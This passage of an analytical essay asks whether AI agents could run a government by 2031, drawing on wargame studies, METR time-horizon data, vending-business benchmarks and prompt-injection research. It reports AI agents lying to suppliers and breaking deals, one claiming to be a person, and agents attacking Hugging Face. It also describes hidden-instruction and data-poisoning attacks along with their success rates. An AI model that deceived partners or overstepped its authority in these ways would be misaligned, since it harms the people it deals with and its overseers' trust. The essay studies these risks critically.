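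The instructions recommended that the models check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but the models checked only once every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, but in eight of them the model never checked during that time. Andrews and colleagues do not claim that checking would have prevented those defeats.

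The models also failed to carry out many of their own plans. The three models with enough data scored between 48% and 66% on completing their plans within ten turns, with half credit for partial completion. They missed some basic steps, such as founding a second city. Allowing 20 turns raised the overall score only from 58% to 63%, so most of the unfinished plans were not just late. The score doesn't distinguish forgetting a plan from sensibly abandoning it when circumstances change.

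A human player sees many warnings on the screen without asking for them, while the models received only the information they requested. Engineers could fix part of this problem by sending the important figures automatically. *SAGA* (2026) describes a similar fix in another Civilization-style game, where AI agents tended to sacrifice city development first. Its designers gave each of six policy areas a separate controller so that urgent events would not disrupt long-term plans. Their system had the highest average score of the six systems compared, and only it scored significantly higher than all the others on city development. Whether AI agents neglect slow-building problems therefore depends partly on how engineers organise the system around the model.

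Neither Civilization study compares its agents with people, but such a comparison exists for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and betray each other. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people and scored more than twice their average. However, Cicero combined a language model with a planning program built for Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested 16 general-purpose language models. Selected models played France in 20 games each against a fixed set of opponents, so their scores cannot be compared with Cicero's.

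### Nuclear crises

The first warnings about escalation came from simpler wargames. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models lead invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues had both language models and national security experts respond to a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. This is one of the few such studies that compare models with people, but the models it tested are now more than two years old.

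Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

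Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. That count seems to cover every action ranked at or above tactical use, including mere threats of a strategic strike, which rank higher. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, from King's College London, gives 95% as the share of games with nuclear threats. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents that the game generated at random to imitate the confusion of war. Such accidents occurred in 86% of games, and Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, mistakes them for the models' own choices.

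GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have made it look cautious.

Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. In some scenarios, the leader was told that the opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated may therefore just have been playing well. Tong Zhao of Princeton, quoted by Jacobs, suggests that models may not understand stakes as humans do. Payne's games can't show which explanation is right. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) reports another wargame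 with AI players, run by League and Dawson, who say that nobody knows the cause yet.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) removed the territory and the scoring. It asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose from a short list of responses to each of 151 scenarios, and collected about 380,000 answers by varying the countries and the wording. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23%. This looks much safer than Payne's results, but these rates are for single decisions, and a crisis involves many. If two leaders each made 16 decisions, each with an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all crises would involve nuclear use.

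The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the models answered only 43% of the escalation questions the same way each time. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

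Wording had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added one sentence saying that the state's survival was at risk and another that mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not significantly change it for the other five models. A threat to a country's survival is relevant information, but the second sentence mentioned an option already on the list.

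### Are newer models better at this?

The most widespread failure in these simulations is neglect. Pokhara's business owners left wages unchanged, GPT-5 Mini's agents starved, and the Civilization players stopped watching their rivals. More capable models seem to do better when the problem is simple enough to calculate, as in GovSim. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the best models of early 2026, missed the available warning in half of their Civilization defeats.

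It is harder to tell whether newer models escalate less, because researchers rarely give old and new models the same test. Jensen and colleagues at least show that some of the instability is avoidable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer all five times on 72% of escalation questions, compared with 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But a more consistent model is not necessarily more cautious, since Gemini also chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model. Research also lags behind model releases. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, ran GovSim with GPT-4.1 and other models that were already more than a year old.

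### What a convincing simulation would need

A simulation could justify giving a machine power only if its citizens responded to policy as people do. Researchers could check this by simulating a real policy whose measured effects do not appear in the model's training data. The Pokhara agents, which saved almost all of a windfall, would probably fail this test. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests language models in the strategy game Freeciv, warns that a good score "does not validate policy recommendations for human societies".

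The scenarios would also have to be unfamiliar. Language models are trained on strategy guides to Civilization, essays on overfishing and writing about Cold War strategy, so they may repeat a known answer instead of working one out. This makes their successes less impressive, but it can't explain why a model would fail to watch its rivals when both its training data and its instructions advise it to.

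Human teams should play the same scenarios with the same tools and information, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an AI's failure is a reason to prefer human government. People also neglect slow-building problems. Canada had to close its northern cod fishery in 1992 after decades of overfishing. Researchers should also test a very simple program as a baseline. In the lake example, a program that always caught 10 tons would have sustained the fish indefinitely, which most of the language models tested in 2024 could not do.

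Something other than a language model should decide what happens in the simulated world. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) comes closest to the structure of a real state, with agents that play institutions such as the treasury, the central bank and parliament under communist, socialist and federal systems. But a language model acting as "Game Master" decides the outcomes, so a bank run can happen only if that model generates one. Another language model judges whether the agents have behaved corruptly.

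The runs would have to be long. In Pokhara, the agents' wealth after two weeks had a correlation of 0.96 with their starting wealth, which suggests that the rich stay rich, but in the single 26-week run the correlation was 0.75. A test of pension policy would need to cover decades, and few of the experiments described here simulate even one year.

Finally, researchers would need about 300 independent simulated terms of office without a disaster to be 95% confident that a governing system causes one in fewer than 1% of its terms. This is probably affordable, because a full game in CivBench costs between $31 and $229 in model fees, so 300 games would cost at most about $69,000. Simulating citizens realistically is much harder, because designers would have to know how people respond to policies that no government has tried.

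## How reliable are AI agents over long work, and how fast is that changing?

A country needs a government that works for years, and long work is harder than short work partly because errors accumulate. Suppose an AI agent gets each decision right 99% of the time, and an error on one decision makes errors on the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that it gets 100 decisions in a row right is

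0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and for 1,000 decisions the chance is about 0.004%.

Many errors in government are harmless, such as a typing mistake in a circular, so what matters most is the rate of serious ones. If p is the chance of a serious error in each decision, a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one requires

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99

which makes p about 0.00001, or one serious error in 100,000 decisions. To be 95% confident of a rate that low from testing alone, engineers would have to watch the system make about 300,000 independent decisions without a serious error.

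Probably no cabinet has ever been this reliable. Countries survive bad decisions because somebody often notices and reverses them in time, and that could also happen under an AI government.

### Correcting errors and repeating them

An agent that errs in 1% of its decisions has a 37% chance of getting through 100 decisions without an error. If it catches nine out of ten errors before they do harm, its chance of getting through without a harmful error rises to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, see an error message and try again. A benefits system gets similar feedback when a bank rejects a payment, but a government gets no such immediate feedback when it passes a flawed pension law.

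Another way to reduce errors is to run three copies of the agent and do what the majority recommends. If each copy errs 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time, and 100 decisions in a row are all correct 97% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Voting would not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

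Errors that occur together can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions in each term of office, with a 99% chance of getting them all right and a 1% chance of misunderstanding something basic and getting them all wrong. Its average error rate is still 1%, but one term in 100 would be catastrophic. An AI government that used one model in every ministry would be closer to this case than to one with independent errors.

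### METR's time horizon

METR has the best-known measure of how much work an agent can do by itself. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It describes how difficult a task is, and an agent with a horizon of two hours may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task. METR measures it as follows:

1. Skilled professionals attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the time for tasks that it cannot test on people.
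2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores most of the attempts automatically, and people check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

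The horizons have grown very fast. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the 50% horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It put the horizon at an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent figures by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and in May METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

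At 80% success, however, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was only 3 hours 6 minutes. Extrapolating the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, but this could be badly wrong. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rightly argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that we can learn little about reliability from a test with a 50% pass mark. Government work such as budgeting needs a much higher success rate.

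METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Of its 228 tasks, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. The best models now complete so many of the tasks that few are left to show where they would fail. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

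Recent reanalyses support the trend more than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

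A doubling also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have been easy for this reason.

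### Work without a score

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite right result, which makes them convenient for testing but unlike most government work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work: a program scores the result, there are no other agents to cooperate or compete with, resources are rarely tight, and few mistakes have serious consequences. All four are different for a finance minister, who negotiates with colleagues and lenders over scarce money, can cause a run on the currency with one careless sentence, and may never learn whether the budget was a good one.

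Even within software, METR reports that the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran tests on it. The time estimates also assume a person who is new to the project. An official who has worked on a tax for ten years might need twenty minutes for a task that takes a newcomer three hours.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. This is fast progress, but success rates vary by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training and only 35% at launching it.

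In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data of this kind to estimate how long a real task can be before the success rate falls below 80%. He estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are more than 30 times longer. Naam writes that newcomers' slowness may explain up to a tenfold difference, but not the whole gap. He finds that the task length at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied.

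Naam's reading and OpenAI's can both be correct, because an agent can get much better at long, difficult tasks and still fail at a fifth of short ones. For a governing system, failures on short tasks may be the more serious problem, because most administrative work consists of a huge number of them. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up. An agent doing a licensing office's work therefore needs only a short time horizon but a very low error rate. An agent acting as head of government also needs a low error rate, and it must keep a long chain of connected decisions consistent.

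In November 2026, METR published new measurements with far longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's report that progress on automatically checkable tasks is still exponential, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

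One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can score thousands of attempts quickly, as in code and mathematics. Researchers don't yet know how well skills learned there carry over to policy. If they carry over well, government will benefit from the trend, but if they carry over only weakly, agents could reach a horizon of several months in software and still have poor judgement about policy. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields, including self-driving and computer use, but with very different horizons and weaker data. Like code and mathematics, those fields have results that somebody can check.

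### Agents that run a business

Running a shop is a better test of long work than writing a program, because stock, prices and money carry over from one day to the next. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, built a simulated shop called Vending-Bench. In the first edition, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more money on average than the one person who tried the same task. Its worst run went wrong after it assumed a delivery had arrived early. It couldn't find the stock, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

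The second edition is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year, and that each model's score is its average over five runs. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and some deliveries come late. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that the agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2 and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days' fees. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, many more than fit in the model's context window, so the agent has to keep notes.

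Newer models earn far more. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished with about $570 on average, barely more than it started with. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so these agents stayed solvent but were not particularly good at business.

In a later competition, three models ran neighbouring vending machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. The agents had instructions to maximise profit,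 so the lies may have raised Opus 5's score. A foreign ministry that behaved this way might also do well for a year, but other states would soon stop signing treaties with it. Higher scores on the benchmark therefore don't always bring a trustworthy AI government closer.

Andon Labs and Anthropic also tested the idea with real customers in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. For about a day, it claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes the loss to mistakes and exploitable discounts that compounded.

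The second phase went much better, and the shop made a profit in most weeks. But Anthropic and Andon Labs had introduced a newer model, new instructions, better tools and extra agents at the same time, so nobody can say how much each change helped. Anthropic thought that simple procedures mattered a lot, such as making the agent look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. An AI chief executive meant to enforce discipline was less successful. It approved most requests for lenient treatment, perhaps because it ran on the same kind of model as the shopkeeper and had the same weaknesses, which is also the problem with majority voting.

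By August 2025, AI agents were running seven real vending machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how the agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people helped with physical jobs such as restocking. These trials are valuable because the customers are real, but mistakes in an office shop do little harm. If the agent orders too many drinks, the company loses a few dollars and finds out within days.

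### How long the trend will last

In METR's January figures, the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast pace is temporary. On this view, companies got quick gains by spending more on reinforcement learning, and progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest.

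Progress could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the results. METR's best guess is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate from the public report, so outsiders can't check it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

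The study changed some forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will be able to replace the staff of an AI company. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an AI that can replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks such an AI is a real possibility for 2027 but puts the probability below 50%.

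Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) no longer rely mainly on the time horizon in their forecasts. They point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be. The problem is worse for government, because people agree less about what a government does than about what programmers do.

Other experts expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May. If artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey used a demanding definition, an AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI would not need to excel at all of these occupations to govern,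 architecture for example, so one that can govern could arrive earlier.

Expert forecasts of AI have often been too slow. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, with Claude Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software seemed much too conservative. But the surprises have mostly come from tasks with clear scores, so they are weaker evidence about how fast AI judgement is improving.

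### What this implies for 2031

Full-time work over a four-year term is about 8,000 hours. The table shows when an agent's horizon would reach that length if it kept doubling at a constant rate.

| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success (16 hours in May 2026) | 2029 | 2031 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success (3 hours 6 minutes) | 2030 | 2032 |
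| METR's tasks, 99% success (about 4 minutes, extrapolated) | 2031 | 2036 |
| OpenAI's real tasks, 80% success (16 minutes in October 2026) | 2031 | 2035 |

These dates are not forecasts, because every row requires more doublings than the roughly eight between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, and a term of office is not a self-contained task with a right answer. The table shows that the choice of success rate matters about as much as the speed of progress. At the faster pace, an agent could reach every success rate in the table by the end of 2031, but at the slower pace it would reach only 50% by then, meaning that half of all terms would fail.

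If the AI Futures forecasters are right, lack of ability probably won't prevent an AI government by 2031. A system that can do years of research without help could presumably draft a budget and trace its effects on every ministry, though people would still have to wait to see how its reforms turned out. If the median expert is right, governments in 2031 will have very good assistants and perhaps a few automated offices, but no AI system fit to be the sole executive. If Naam is right, even the automated offices will need staff to redo a good deal of routine work.

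The Forecasting Research Institute's median looks too late for the abilities that benchmarks measure. It is harder to say whether it is too late for governing, because existing measures leave out much of the job. None follows a real decision for ten years or tests whether an agent can choose which problems deserve a government's attention. Vending-Bench tests agents against dishonest suppliers, but not against a foreign power that spends years studying their habits. A success rate also doesn't show whether a failing agent stops and asks for help or does something nobody authorised, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. No published test is large enough to detect a serious error rate of one in 100,000 decisions.

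## Would the system hold up in unfamiliar crises and against manipulation?

An error rate from a test applies only to conditions like those in the test. Governments also face crises that nobody has seen before, and people who study the government in order to manipulate it. These problems need different defences because people, unlike droughts, can look for weaknesses and try again after each failure, as smugglers do with customs systems.

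### When the data stop fitting

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers train or test a system and those in which people use it. Training lowers the average error across all examples, so rare situations have little influence on what the system learns. If one decision in 1,000 is made during a crisis, a system can be right 99.9% of the time and still get every crisis decision wrong.

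Sometimes only the mix of cases changes, as when a hospital starts to see older patients. A change in what the data mean is more dangerous. Before 2020, a collapse in restaurant spending usually meant that people had less money, but in the spring of 2020 it mostly meant that governments had closed restaurants.

The pandemic also caused errors in medical software. Many American hospitals use a program from the company Epic that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk looks high. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that daily alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% as the pandemic began, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts were probably correct, because Covid-19 can itself cause sepsis. But the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 because too many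 were false alarms.

Human experts did badly in those months too. Economists expected the American employment report for May 2020 to show a loss of about 8 million jobs, but it showed a gain of 2.5 million. Still, a doctor knew about the virus and could work out why the alerts had multiplied, while the sepsis program had only the patient records its designers had chosen. A language model can read the news too, so its performance in a new crisis would depend on whether it can reason about a situation for which it has no examples.

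### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 tests this with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the controls and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs, so an ordinary person doesn't score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester's score at about 48%.

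By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI blamed much of the low score on the harness, the program that connects a model to the games. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

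In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. The like-for-like rise from GPT-5.6 Sol was from 7.8% to 62.7%. Many reports instead compared the 7.8% with the 99.9%, which came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains.

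The lower figure is the fair one for comparing models. The higher one is probably more relevant to a governing system, because nobody would deliberately build one that forgot its reasoning after every decision. With the better memory, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. Because the games were unfamiliar to it, this result is evidence against the view that language models can only repeat patterns from their training data.

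### Why a bank run is harder than a puzzle

ARC Prize cautions that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. A player can also press a button just to see what happens and lose only a few moves, but a government can't experiment like this during a bank run.

Suppose 100 savers have £100 each in a bank that has lent out most of the money and can raise only £6,000 at short notice. If up to 60 of them want their money back today, the bank can pay them all. But a saver who expects more than 60 others to withdraw has reason to withdraw before they do. The same bank could therefore have a quiet day or collapse, and a machine couldn't predict which from the bank's books alone. It would have to predict what savers expect other savers to do, and its own announcements would change those expectations. In September 2007, news that the Bank of England was supporting the mortgage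 lender Northern Rock set off a run, which stopped only when the government guaranteed the deposits a few days later.

War has the same difficulty, with an opponent who chooses some moves because nobody expects them. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that AI models can handle some new problems, but they are much weaker evidence of how a model would perform in a crisis where other participants react to it and it gets only one attempt.

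### Why people would try to steer it

The British government spends more than £1.2 trillion a year, and 0.01% of that is over £120 million. Even a slight manipulation of a governing system, such as a more lenient reading of one tax rule or a higher score for one tender, could therefore be worth enough to pay for years of work on how to achieve it.

Much of the manipulation would be legal. Suppose a government gives £5,000 to every firm that scores at least 60 on an environmental form, and a firm can raise its score by one point with £500 of cosmetic changes. Any firm with a true score between 50 and 60 then gains by making enough changes to pass. If the government raises the pass mark to 70, firms below 60 no longer gain by doing this, but those between 60 and 70 have to pay for cosmetic changes to get a grant they deserve. Real firms respond to thresholds too. In France, an unusual number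 of firms stop growing at 49 employees because labour rules become stricter at 50.

Foreign states would adapt as well. If a governing system responds to border incidents only when somebody dies, a hostile neighbour can move the fence a little every night. Pournaras and colleagues warn that predictability makes control easier, including control by manipulation. They mainly mean companies and governments that predict people, but the same applies to people who can predict their government. If the system runs on a model that anyone can rent, or if spies steal a copy, a hostile state could also test thousands of approaches in private and use only the one that works, which it could not do with a human leader.

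Tax authorities guard against manipulation by keeping their audit formulas secret and choosing some cases at random. That works for inspections, but people need to know the law to obey it, so a government has to make many of its rules predictable.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A system that performs very well on average can still fail badly in some situations, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human, although the program was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, then learned its strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

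KataGo had learned by playing itself, and the attackers deliberately created a distribution shift by steering it into a kind of position that had rarely come up in those games.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three later defences: training on examples of the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same weakness. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so repairs should be easier there than in government. However, an amateur watching KataGo could have seen the danger, which suggests that even a less skilled human supervisor can catch errors that a machine misses.

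### Prompt injection and data poisoning

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in that material and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025): a CV containing a hidden instruction for a recruitment system to approve the candidate. Almost everything a government reads, including tax returns, tenders, petitions and diplomatic messages, comes from somebody with an interest in the decision.

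Databases once had a similar flaw, called SQL injection, in which they could run text entered in a web form as a command. Engineers can prevent it by making the database treat such text only as data. David C argues that a language model offers no equivalent fix, because it only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever properly eliminate prompt injection, and he advises against using language models in systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams against people. Both are expert judgements about today's kind of model, not proofs.

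Data poisoning corrupts a model through its training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The experiment did not show that so few documents could plant something subtler, such as a bias towards one country's exports. Still, a foreign state could easily publish 250 documents, and ordinary tests would miss a reaction to a phrase that they didn't contain.

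### How often attacks succeed

AI agents used to be very vulnerable to manipulation. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou et al. took attacks from a 2025 competition and assembled a set that succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested.

A later competition found much lower rates. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. Some attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants knew more about each task than a real attacker normally would, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower. But even 0.5% could be too high for a government.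 If a tax office's system read a million outside documents a day, and one in 10,000 contained an attack, a 0.5% success rate would mean one successful attack every two days on average.

Attackers succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate after 100 would be about 99%, so some tasks must have been much harder to break than others.

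The setting also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a graphical interface in another test, attackers got through 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on. Claude Opus 5 has done better, according to Anthropic figures cited in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, they succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

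Few tests resemble government work, but *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) comes close. It describes attacks that planted text in documents models used for compliance work, which is roughly what a firm might try on an automated regulator. The attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-4o resisted some kinds of attack fairly well, but attacks involving falsification succeeded against it in every trial, and a dishonest firm would probably find that kind most useful.

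The most worrying recent results come from a Google DeepMind paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which used groups of AI agents as the attackers. The table shows in how many of 100 scenarios each model resisted the attack.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
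|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

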